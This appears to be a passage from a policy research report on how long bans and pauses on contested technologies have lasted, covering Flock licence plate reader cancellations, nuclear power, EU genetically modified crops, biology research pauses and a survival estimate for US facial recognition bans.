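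If 1,650 new customers had joined evenly over eight months, about 206 would have joined in August, when 90 left. That ratio is about 2.3 to one, well below ten to one. The network was probably still growing, but by much less than the company's figure suggests. The 214 departures equal about 4% of 5,000 communities. A year at August's pace would remove about 1,080, or more than a fifth.

### San Diego's sixth vote

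San Diego signed its contract with Ubicquia, a streetlight technology company, in September 2023 without inviting competing bids, according to *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia* (LaCava and Lee, 2025). Flock provided the plate-reading technology for about 500 streetlight cameras, at a total cost of $2 million a year.

In November 2025, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board wanted the city to stop using the readers. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) said neither Flock nor the police were complying with the city's surveillance ordinance. Mayor Todd Gloria acknowledged that a configuration error the year before had briefly let police elsewhere in California search the city's database, KPBS (2025) reported. He said the city had since switched off that feature and begun weekly audits.

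Police said the readers had helped in more than 600 investigations and 420 arrests, and had helped recover $5.8 million in stolen property, according to Tamrat. Those totals don't show how many cases detectives would have solved without the readers. But Sean Elo-Rivera, a councillor who opposed them, accepted that they were effective "if you are watching everyone, all the time". The council voted 5–3 that December to keep the readers, with one abstention, Times of San Diego reported.

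In June 2026 four of the nine councillors tried to remove the contract from the budget, one short of a majority, according to Voice of San Diego. Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the readers, changed sides in October because immigrant families were afraid of them. On 21 October a committee voted to end the programme, but Mayor Gloria could still veto a vote by the full council (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). Opponents needed six votes to override him and apparently had five. Gloria had said that month that limiting the readers would mean "making life easier for criminals".

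On 12 November, reporters revealed that police had allegedly used the readers in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. This was worse for the programme than one officer's private misconduct, because the department itself had run the searches. Raul Campillo, who had supported the programme, turned against it that day, giving opponents their sixth vote. Mayor Gloria promised the next day not to use his veto, according to a KPBS report republished as PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). The council would probably have overridden a veto anyway. PANA, an immigrant and refugee group, had helped lead the campaign.

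The council voted 7–0 on 16 November, with two members absent. By noon the next day, only two police administrators still had access to the system, so that they could wind it down. Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras at no cost, and the city was working with Flock to erase all records that police had not already saved as evidence. San Diego appears to be the largest city to have switched off its network, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune article that PANA republished as *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). Police in Los Angeles, a larger city, had said in July that they would not renew their contract, but in September they were still negotiating with Flock over who would own the data.

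### New Bedford's ban on cameras that were already off

A police review in New Bedford in August 2026 found that an officer had allegedly used licence plate readers to track her ex-girlfriend. The department suspended the programme before the council voted. Protesters shut down a council meeting, and on 25 August the council unanimously asked for the cameras to be covered or removed, GBH reported.

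In September the council passed a temporary ordinance to continue the shutdown. Councillor Shane Burgo said he wanted "tangible" regulation, not a permanent ban (Lennon, 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). On 8 October the city gave Flock written notice that it would not renew the contract, which expired on 12 November (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*).

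The mayor, Jon Mitchell, nevertheless vetoed the temporary ban. He proposed his own rules for plate readers and said they could be "the national model", though an ACLU lawyer disagreed (Bianchi, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*, 2026). The council overrode him by 8 votes to 3 in November. Mitchell called this "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" (Focal News, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*, 2026).

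After the override, the mayor can no longer bring Flock back under his own rules without the council's agreement, though the vote didn't switch off any cameras. Providence, Rhode Island, where 60 cameras were at stake, may face the same dispute. Its council voted 9–3 on 3 December to ban plate readers on city property, and the mayor promised a veto, which was still pending two days later, according to Focal News' *Providence Residents Divided on Flock Camera Ban as Mayor Smiley Prepares Veto* (2026).

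### What police could still do after a cancellation

A vote to cancel does not always remove the cameras promptly. Haverhill, Massachusetts, complained in November that Flock had ignored its cancellation notices, and ordered the company to take down 19 readers by the end of the month. Cambridge removed 16 readers in October 2025, but Flock technicians installed two more in late November without the city's knowledge. The technicians were following an old work order that should have been cancelled, according to the City of Cambridge (2025). The city then ended the contract. Secure Justice's tracker uses the date of the vote or announcement, so some of the cities it lists may still have had working cameras.

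Cities can also buy plate readers from other companies. Albany, California, considered a smaller Motorola system as its Flock contract ended, but the council rejected it over privacy and immigration concerns, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026). In December 2025, San Diego's council leaders asked police to look at other suppliers, but the council later gave up on plate readers altogether. Axon, the body camera maker, also sells readers, and police in New Castle County, Delaware, use them. A city that objects only to Flock's contract terms or data sharing may therefore switch to another company's cameras. Providence's ordinance would prevent that because it covers Flock and other plate readers.

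Police without cameras may still be able to search Flock's network. Arizona agencies without contracts ran 110,000 Flock searches through free access deals, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). Police in Swampscott, Massachusetts, had access to the Flock database of neighbouring Lynn until an officer misused it. These agencies may not have cancelled a contract, but a department that had could seek similar access.

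Leakage is still more limited than with facial recognition. Suburban police can run a face search on a photo that city detectives email them, as happened in Austin, but they can't look up where a car was on a San Diego street if no camera recorded it there. Once a city removes its readers, it collects no new records for anyone to search. But drivers still pass cameras in other towns, and private owners can keep theirs. New Bern, North Carolina, says it neither owns nor leases any Flock cameras, yet its mayor found some on city property and had them moved.

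Many cities kept their readers and changed the rules. San Jose's council voted unanimously in March 2026 to keep the network but scale back parts of it, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). The police chief's plan cut the storage period from one year to 30 days and banned cameras around places of worship and some health facilities, according to ABC7 News' *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage*. The shorter period alone reduces the stored records by about 92%, if traffic stays constant. This makes it much harder to trace someone's movements over months, but hardly affects a search for a car stolen yesterday.

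Other places moved towards more use. Charlotte was considering an expansion in late November, despite the arrest of an officer for misuse, and North Carolina had just made plate readers permanent. Stricter rules have not always ended the dispute. New Bedford and San Diego had both tightened access before misuse by their own police led to the end of their programmes.

### Poles, renewal dates and council votes

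Plate readers are easier for residents to notice than facial recognition searches, which happen at a desk. Flock's cameras stand on roadside poles, and volunteers with the DeFlock project map them. In New Bedford, councillors had not noticed the purchase of the cameras, but the cameras' visibility partly made up for this. Being visible also makes the cameras easy to attack, and residents around Atlanta have reportedly destroyed some.

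Opponents need a majority to pass a ban, but when a Flock contract expires, supporters need one to renew it, and they must also defend the cost. Fort Wayne's council voted 8–0 against the cameras after its contract came up in summer 2026 (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). Columbia, Missouri, voted 5–2 against renewal in November after dozens of residents spoke at a hearing (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*).

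Supporters of the cameras can also win renewal votes. Cleveland's council voted 9–6 in August to keep 100 cameras for only six more months, according to Signal Cleveland, so opponents can try again in early 2027. Not every council gets such a vote. In Binghamton, New York, the mayor had the authority to end the contract, and councillors could only urge him to use it. He defended the cameras, calling them "a vital part of hundreds of police investigations".

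Removals of Flock's cameras surged in 2026. Secure Justice recorded 49 departures from 2021 to the end of 2025, and at least 165 in the next eight months. Visible cameras and expiring contracts probably make removal easier, but they can't explain the surge because Flock had both for years before it. The immigration crackdown and the misuse scandals changed public opinion, and each cancellation gave campaigners elsewhere an example to cite. Contract renewals then gave angry residents a decision they could influence within months, which opponents of facial recognition have rarely had.

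The backlash has also crossed party lines, which the facial recognition bans did not. In late August, Florida barred all plate readers from state highways, and Texas's governor blocked state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Both governors are Republicans, and Florida's, Ron DeSantis, said that a trip to a roadside store was "none of the government's damn business". The opposition may be broader because nearly every adult in those states drives past the cameras, while far fewer people expect police to search for their face. A broad coalition should make reversals less likely.

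Nobody knows yet how long the removals will last. More than three-quarters of those on Secure Justice's August list happened in 2026, so most were less than a year old in early December. A city that dropped Flock in August 2026 would have to stay without it until March 2028 to match even the 19 months that New Orleans's facial recognition ban lasted.

San Diego is the one long precedent. Around 2016, the city agreed to spend $30 million on sensors and cameras in its streetlights, supposedly to measure traffic and parking. Police began using the video in 2018, residents objected, and all 3,000 cameras were off by late summer 2020. About three years later, the city signed a contract to replace them. The new network had a sixth as many cameras, but it could search for a car by its plate.

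## Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and paused biology research

Technologies with longer histories than facial recognition or licence plate readers show a much wider range of delays. In the 1970s, scientists who were worried about engineered bacteria put off some of their experiments for seven months. Italy closed its last nuclear reactors by 1990 and is only now writing rules for new ones.

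### The 45-year gap in American nuclear power

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has studied valuable technologies that societies held back out of caution. In the group's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he writes that regulation made new nuclear power plants uneconomical in the United States while the rest of the economy kept growing. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023, and says the listener might have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse.

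He admits in a footnote that the claim is "not quite fair". The 45 years run from the start of work on one reactor, Shearon Harris in North Carolina, to the completion of another, Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia. A third, Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee, opened in 2016, but its construction began in 1973. The accurate claim is that nobody in the United States both began and finished a power reactor between 1978 and 2023. The gap is shorter by other measures.

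| Measure | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of one reactor to completion of another | Shearon Harris, 1978 | Vogtle 3, 2023 | 45 years |
| One construction start to the next | Shearon Harris, 1978 | Vogtle 3, 2013 | 35 years |
| One completion to the next | Watts Bar 1, 1996 | Watts Bar 2, 2016 | 20 years |

Americans also got more nuclear electricity during the first part of the gap, because utilities kept finishing reactors they had already started. The nuclear share of US electricity rose from about 11% in 1980 to about 20% by the end of the decade and has stayed there. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated the industry, had projected 55.8% by 2000. The delay is already 26 years if measured against that forecast, but the forecast was probably too high even without protests, because utilities then expected electricity demand to keep growing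 fast.

### Fewer plants and less practice

Heninger's 2023 case study of nuclear power for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation*, attributes the slowdown mainly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator. Opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s but never won a national ban. The commission kept adding safety rules, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

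A second effect then made the first one worse, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Manufacturers usually get cheaper with practice, and their costs tend to fall by a constant percentage each time total output doubles:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and b sets how quickly costs fall. Nuclear plants seem to have followed this pattern until about 1970. Then regulation and protest reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned less and costs stayed high, which discouraged further orders.

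This loop is plausible, but it can explain only a small part of a ninefold increase. Suppose each doubling of the number of reactors built cuts costs by 20%. A country that stops at 100 reactors instead of 400 misses two doublings, so its next reactor costs about 1.56 times (1/0.8²) what it would have cost after building 400.

There is also evidence that practice did not make American plants cheaper to build. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined five decades of US data and found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first. Over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings, which keep radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules, according to the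 study's summary on the website of IAEE, an association of energy economists. Costs also rose in France, from about $1,000 to $2,300 per kilowatt between the 1970s and the 1990s, although France built 58 reactors in a single national programme. South Korea is the main exception to this pattern of rising costs.

Builders' lack of recent practice better explains why nuclear construction was so hard to restart. *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (Davis 2011), an economist's review of the industry, reports that American engineering firms had lost much of their experience and that only one factory in the world could forge a certain type of reactor vessel. The first new reactors in Finland and France after a long break both opened more than a decade late. Inspectors had found porous concrete at one site and misplaced steel at the other.

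### Weak demand, expensive loans and cheap gas

The rival explanation is that utilities would have stopped building reactors even without the opposition. Orders collapsed after 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 1974, American utilities had 54 reactors running and 197 on order, and they finished fewer than half of the 197.

*Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a report by the US Energy Information Administration, examined the 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982. Utilities often gave more than one reason for a cancellation.

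| Reason given by utilities | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in demand for electricity | About 50 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing regulations and licensing delays | 37 |
| Another source of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| State refused permission | 6 |

Utilities had a motive to blame outside events, because state commissions let them recover only prudent spending. The agency therefore checked the utilities' stated reasons against industry-wide data and found that demand forecasts had fallen. It judged that regulation alone was not a sufficient reason to cancel a plant. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors on power plants of all kinds, also listed weaker demand and financing first, ahead of slow regulation and doubts about nuclear power.

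Weak demand can't fully explain the reactor cancellations either, since it should have hurt coal plants as well. Utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units from 1972 to 1982, with a combined capacity about a fifth that of the cancelled reactors. Reactors were more vulnerable because they cost more and took longer to build.

Long construction times also made high interest rates much more damaging. Davis reports that reactors ordered in the 1950s took about 5 years to build on average, and those ordered in the 1970s took 14. If a utility borrows evenly over T years at an interest rate r, its debt at the end is (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT) times what it spent on construction.

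| Interest rate | Interest added over 5 years | Interest added over 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 45% |
| 10% | 30% | 118% |

Doubling the interest rate adds 16 percentage points to the cost of a quick project and 73 to the cost of a slow one. Most studies attribute the slower construction largely to changing regulation. So regulation partly caused some of the cancellations that utilities blamed on financing, and the two explanations can't be fully separated.

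Cheap gas helps explain nuclear power's decline only in the later decades, because gas was a minor competitor in the 1970s. It fits the failed revival of the 2000s well. Companies applied to build 24 reactors in 2007 and 2008, when gas prices were at a record high. Prices fell sharply in 2009 and applications almost stopped, two years before the Fukushima accident in Japan.

Only some of the regulation came from protest. Experience with running reactors had revealed real safety problems, and Heninger is unsure whether activists deliberately used the rules to stop construction. Opponents did win some direct victories. California stopped approving sites for new plants in 1976, and New York's governor and a utility closed the finished Shoreham plant in 1989 because of fears that nearby residents could not escape an accident. But according to the utilities, at most 43 of the 100 cancellations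 involved regulation or a state's refusal. Opposition probably lengthened the American gap by years, but attributing all 45 years to it would seriously overestimate its effect.

### Italy after the ban

In Italy, the public's role is much clearer. The country had four reactors when voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and it had closed them all by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, three months after Fukushima.

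On 23 September 2026, Italy's Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. The law does not authorise any reactor, but gives the government a year to write rules on licensing, safety and waste, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). Nearly 39 years after the referendum, construction is still years away. About 55% of Italians now support the new types of plant. However, the small reactors the government prefers would cost €3–6 billion each, and an energy adviser quoted in the article expects little interest from private investors.

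Italy's ban ended nuclear generation in the country, but Italians kept using nuclear electricity imported from neighbouring countries. City bans on facial recognition have shown similar leakage.

A restart can be much faster where the reactors are still standing. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. On 28 November 2026, about 62% of voters backed a return to nuclear power, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The vote doesn't authorise a restart, but the state power company had already applied for one. The economy minister has said the Maanshan plant could run again as soon as 2028, about three years after the last reactor closed, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 and is dismantling them, although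 former plant managers argued in June 2026 that engineers could still bring some back (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)).

### Europe's halt on modified crops

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops in October 1998 without passing a law. Companies needed EU approval for each crop, and enough national governments objected to block the process. In June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, said they would hold up new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn after ministers failed to agree. A WTO panel later ruled that the halt had caused undue delay.

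The halt lasted about five and a half years, but its end hardly changed what European farmers grew. They still plant essentially one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved before the halt, and most of it grows in Spain. The chemical company BASF won approval for a modified potato in 2010 and gave up on it two years later. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and 17 soon did.

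In 2019, farmers planted modified crops on 71.5 million hectares in the United States, 52.8 million in Brazil, 24 million in Argentina and 12.5 million in Canada, compared with about 0.11 million in the EU. American farmers had planted about 1.5 million hectares in 1996, the first year of large-scale use. The EU has never grown more than about a tenth of that, so by this measure it is already 30 years behind the United States, more than five times the length of the formal halt.

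Opposition was not the only cause of that lag. Soybeans and cotton account for much of the modified area in the Americas, and Europe grows little of either. The approved maize also resists a pest that is mainly a problem in southern Europe. But a gap this large is hard to explain without opposition, because Spanish farmers chose the maize when they could, and French farmers had begun planting it before France banned it in 2008.

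Trade weakened the European restrictions, much as it had weakened Italy's nuclear ban. European livestock eat a lot of imported soy, most of it modified. In Brazil, a court blocked herbicide-tolerant soybeans in 1998, but farmers in the south planted seed smuggled from Argentina. The government legalised the harvest in 2003 and passed a general law on modified crops in 2005. Brazil's ban was far harder to enforce than a ban on reactors because seeds are easy to hide and farmers can save and replant them.

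Newer gene-editing methods, such as CRISPR, change a plant's DNA at a chosen point and often add no genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the strict rules for modified crops also applied to plants made this way. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reports in *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) that the EU replaced that position on 17 June 2026 after more than eight years of negotiations.

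The new regulation divides gene-edited plants into two groups, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional once regulators have verified them. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation. The rules will apply two years after the regulation enters into force, so farmers can't use the easier route before mid-2028, about ten years after the court ruling.

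At Parliament's request, the easier route excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or produce their own insecticide. Nearly all the modified crops in the Americas have one or both of those traits, so the EU has relaxed its rules but kept them strict for the products that first provoked the opposition. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that farm animals and microorganisms still have no comparable route.

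### Research pauses that ended in rules

Research pauses have usually been much shorter. Biologists started the first one, so it is not an example of public backlash, but it shows how quickly research on a frightening technology can resume.

| Pause | Scope | Dates | How it ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, worldwide | Two kinds of experiment, voluntary | July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists agreed on safety precautions | 7 months |
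| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge, Massachusetts | Riskier work at Harvard and MIT | July 1976 to February 1977 | City passed a safety ordinance | 7 months |
| Bird flu transmission, worldwide | Making the virus spread between mammals, voluntary | January 2012 to January 2013 | Researchers declared it over | 12 months |
| Gain of function, United States | Federal funding for some work on three viruses | October 2014 to December 2017 | Government introduced case-by-case review | 38 months |

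Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone experiments that could give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, but kept the most dangerous ones off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in June 1976.

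Public opposition came later. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings when Harvard planned a new laboratory, and the city council stopped the riskier work while a panel of residents studied it. The panel supported the research with extra safeguards.

The rules that replaced the pause slowed some scientists more than others. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly to a military laboratory in England to work with the human insulin gene under the required containment. Genentech, a new company in California, avoided the strictest rules by assembling the gene from chemicals, and in September it announced that bacteria had made human insulin. The product went on sale in the early 1980s, about eight years after Berg's letter, so the seven-month pause can't have delayed the industry much.

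Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The dispute was over experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread through the air between mammals. After accidents at federal laboratories raised safety concerns, the US government stopped funding new work of this kind on 17 October 2014 and asked researchers to pause existing projects. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but officials later let ten continue. It didn't cover research funded privately or by other governments.

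On 19 December 2017 the government ended the 38-month pause and required a special review before it would fund the riskiest studies. Two bird flu laboratories got approval in 2018, after waiting about four years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A forecast based only on the length of the first pause would have missed the possibility of a second.

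Opponents have been more successful against field tests of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts puts the possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in Sweden, meant only to test equipment, after the Saami Council, an Indigenous organisation, and environmental groups objected. The team abandoned the project in 2024. In June 2024 the council of Alameda, California, one of the first cities to ban facial recognition, stopped researchers from spraying sea-salt particles from an old aircraft carrier. But publications on the subject increased more than twentyfold in the two years after the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, and a British public agency agreed in 2025 to fund small outdoor experiments, so Heninger goes too far in writing that opposition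 "has prevented even research from being done".

### Are long pauses normal?

Heninger concludes from such cases that people shouldn't be surprised when regulation slows and then stops a frightening technology. "This is not death or dystopia - it's normal," he writes. His other examples include biological weapons, the genetic modification of humans and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He says most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. He was answering people who thought only a worldwide police state could stop AI, and even a single long pause under ordinary institutions is useful evidence against that claim.

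Heninger's examples are much weaker evidence of how often long pauses happen. AI Impacts looked for technologies that societies had resisted, so its collection leaves out most of the frightening technologies that went ahead, such as recombinant DNA. Heninger recognises part of the problem, writing that effective bans don't happen by default and take "a concerted effort". Some of the pauses were also less complete than they sound. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them, and between 1970 and 2018 scientists ran at least 60 trials that infected volunteers. American nuclear construction stopped for decades while France, South Korea and China kept building, although Heninger argues that research on new designs slowed everywhere.

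Critics of the comparison with AI can also point out that a nuclear plant needs a large site and years of work, which gives neighbours and regulators time to stop it. A modified crop needed approval before anyone in the EU could sell it, and most virologists depend on public grants. Software often faces none of these constraints. AI Impacts itself notes that a reactor under construction is soon obvious, whereas outsiders may not be able to tell whether a datacentre is training an AI or updating a search engine.

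The economic historian Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, offers a way to describe the difference. He treats a society's decision on a new technology as a mixture of three methods:

G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

G_M is the market outcome, G_D is the decision of an authorised body such as a regulator, court or parliament, and G_V is the result of a popular vote. The weights α and β can be read as the shares of decisions that a society leaves to the market and to authorised bodies. α is close to zero for a reactor, but it was close to one for facial recognition in its early years because officers signed up for free trials and departments bought what they liked.

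Mokyr also observes that fears about health and safety nearly always reduce the market's share. If he is right, the absence of a gatekeeper is partly a political choice, and a government can add one later. Heninger similarly argues that governments could regulate the hardware behind advanced AI, because training the leading models takes a great deal of specialised equipment from a few suppliers.

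That reply helps less with facial recognition, because the software already exists and runs on ordinary computers. Heninger himself writes that stopping an invention is much easier than stopping its spread. But the police are unusual users, because a legislature can restrict what they do with software that it could never remove from the market. Under Sweden's permit rule, police need approval to use live facial recognition, just as modified crops needed approval from the start. The rule does not restrict a private person with a camera and a laptop.

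## How long the delays lasted and what made them longer

Restrictions on contested technologies have lasted from seven months (recombinant DNA experiments) to 39 years and counting (nuclear power in Italy). Most restrictions on facial recognition have lasted between one and eight years. More than half of them are still in force, so nobody knows how long they will last.

| Case | From | Until | Length by December 2026 | Leakage or substitution | Users affected |
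|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview, US private market | May 2022 | In force | 55 months | None known | Private firms in most states, not police |
| Clearview, Canada | July 2020 | In force | 77 months | None known | All Canadian customers |
| San Francisco ban | May 2019 | In force, weaker since 2024 | 91 months | 5 known searches | City departments |
| Austin resolution | June 2020 | In force | 78 months | 13 known sets of results | City departments |
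| New Orleans ban | December 2020 | July 2022 | 19 months | None documented | City departments |
| Virginia ban | July 2021 | July 2022 | 12 months | State police kept access | Local police |
| California body cameras | January 2020 | December 2022 | 36 months | Searches of other footage | All police in the state |
| Amazon's pause | June 2020 | No known end | 78 months | Rival suppliers | Few US police departments |
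| Axon's pause | June 2019 | December 2025 (trial) | 77 months | Searches of stills | 61% of major city forces, by Axon's count |
| Facebook name suggestions | November 2021 | In force | 61 months | Face search engines | All Facebook users |
| South Wales live scanning | August 2020 | Resumed under new rules | Unclear | None known | One of over 40 local forces |
| EU live scanning | February 2025 | In force, with exceptions | 22 months | None known | Police in nearly all 27 countries |
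| Flock cancellations | Mostly 2026 | Mostly in force | Mostly under 12 months | Other suppliers, nearby cameras | About 4% of Flock's communities by August |
| US reactor construction | 1978 | 2013 | 35 years | None | All US utilities |
| Italian nuclear power | 1987 | In force | 39 years | Imported nuclear electricity | Whole country |
| EU approval of modified crops | October 1998 | May 2004 | 67 months | Imported modified soy | All EU farmers |
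| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | February 1975 | 7 months | None known | Laboratories worldwide |
| Gain-of-function research | October 2014 | December 2017 | 38 months | Private and foreign funding | Federally funded US work |

Five of the 17 local bans that EFF compared in 2022 let police use facial recognition results that somebody else had obtained. A few bans also apply beyond the city's own staff. Portland, Oregon, for example, has barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public since January 2021.

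### Estimating how long a US ban lasts

The 27 known US state and local restrictions on facial recognition are the 24 that city and county councils and voters adopted from 2019 to 2023, plus statewide restrictions in Virginia, California and Vermont. Four had ended by December 2026. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when many patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can estimate how long restrictions last using both those four and the 23 that had not ended. *Facial Recognition Laws in the United States*, a list by the Indian digital rights project Panoptic, dates Vermont's ban to October 2020.

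The calculation takes each age at which a restriction ended and asks how many restrictions had lasted at least that long. Call that number n, and the number that ended at that age d. The share that got past that age is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares gives the probability S(t) that a restriction lasts longer than t months:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every ending up to month t

| Age in months | What ended | Restrictions that had lasted this long | Share getting past this age | Running product |
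|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Virginia | 27 | 26/27 | 96% |
| 17 | Baltimore | 26 | 25/26 | 93% |
| 19 | New Orleans | 25 | 24/25 | 89% |
| 36 | California | 24 | 23/24 | 85% |

An estimated 85% of restrictions last longer than three years. The median length can't be estimated yet because far more than half of them are still in force.

A restriction that is still in force counts in n up to its present age and then drops out. Anchorage's ban, for example, was 44 months old in December 2026, so it is evidence only about the first 44 months. San Francisco weakened its ban in 2024, at 58 months. If that counts as a reversal, the estimate falls from 85% to 85% × 21/22, or 81%, because 22 restrictions, not including Anchorage's, remain in the calculation at 58 months.

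Excluding the 23 restrictions that have not ended greatly changes the estimate of how long restrictions last. The four that have ended lasted 21 months on average, and none lasted more than 36. From those four alone, one would conclude that a ban usually ends within two years and never lasts more than three.

The 85% estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 27 cases. A standard 95% interval runs from about 68% to 94%, and it should be wider still because councils copied one another. Some repeals may also have gone unnoticed. If three small towns had quietly dropped their bans within three years, the estimate would be 74%. Many such repeals seem unlikely, since the Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) still counted 23 local jurisdictions with facial recognition laws last December, though not all of those laws are bans.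 PublicSource also reported that Pittsburgh police could use the technology with the council's approval, which makes that city's restriction closer to a permit rule than a ban.

Errors in the starting dates affect the estimate less. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro 2025), an economics thesis at the University of Virginia, dates Baltimore's restriction to August 2021, while Panoptic gives September 2020. Using the earlier date lengthens the restriction from 17 months to 27 but leaves the estimate at 85%. The thesis also lists Worcester and Springfield, Massachusetts, which are missing from the 24. Adding both as survivors raises the estimate to 86%.

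A more serious problem is that the method assumes the risk of ending depends on a restriction's age, but the four restrictions that ended did so at very different ages, all between July and December 2022. Baltimore's and California's had expiry dates from the start, and Virginia and New Orleans changed their laws when violent crime was high. The risk of reversal seems to have depended more on political conditions at the time than on a ban's age. No other restriction on the list is known to have ended in the four years since.

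### Whether police adoption slowed across the country

Lasting bans may do little to slow national adoption if they cover few people. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in October 2016 that about half of Americans lived where police used facial recognition, as Taliaferro recounts. That was two and a half years before the first city ban. The city and county bans still in force cover about 1.8% of the population. If police adoption were growing by ten percentage points a year, losing 1.8 points would set national adoption back by about two months.

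Any larger slowdown would have to come from departments that faced no ban but hesitated because of lawsuits, bad publicity or the loss of a supplier. It would appear as a fall, from about 2019, in the share of remaining non-users that started using facial recognition each year, even if the total number of users kept rising.

The available data can't show whether that happened. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, uses federal survey data on police in 1,136 cities, but only for 2016, so it can't show a trend. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, a 2024 study by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, comes closer, using the different dates when police in 268 cities adopted the technology between 1997 and 2020. But its data end only 19 months after San Francisco's vote, in a year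 disrupted by the pandemic.

A hypothetical example shows how little one such year can reveal. Suppose that 150 of the 268 cities had not adopted facial recognition by the start of 2020, and that 8% of non-users normally adopt it each year. We would then expect twelve new users in 2020. If backlash cut the adoption rate by a third, we would expect eight, but even without backlash, chance would produce eight or fewer about one year in seven. Over five years, we would expect about 51 new users without backlash and 36 with it, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Extending the city-by-city dates to 2025 could therefore show whether a slowdown of that size took place, though not whether protest caused it.

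Such a study would also need honest records from the police. Vice's *Facial recognition is racist. Why aren't more cities banning it?* reports that successful bans often followed revelations that police had lied about using the technology. Milwaukee police banned facial recognition in February 2026 after a public outcry. The ACLU of Wisconsin had waited five months for the department's records and threatened to sue. Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026) reports that the department then replied that it didn't track requests for facial recognition in individual investigations. A search of city emails from 2020 to 2025 found the phrase "facial recognition" in 196,688 of them.

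Available records show that police use of facial recognition before the restrictions varied widely from place to place. Minneapolis police had used the county sheriff's system 237 times in the five years before the city's ban, or about four times a month, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. In Massachusetts, the ACLU obtained emails in which police asked the state to search its driving-licence photographs. Taliaferro compared these emails with the list of eight cities and towns that later adopted restrictions, and found that police in Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville had made such requests. The other four had no recorded use, so their restrictions initially had little or no police use to stop.

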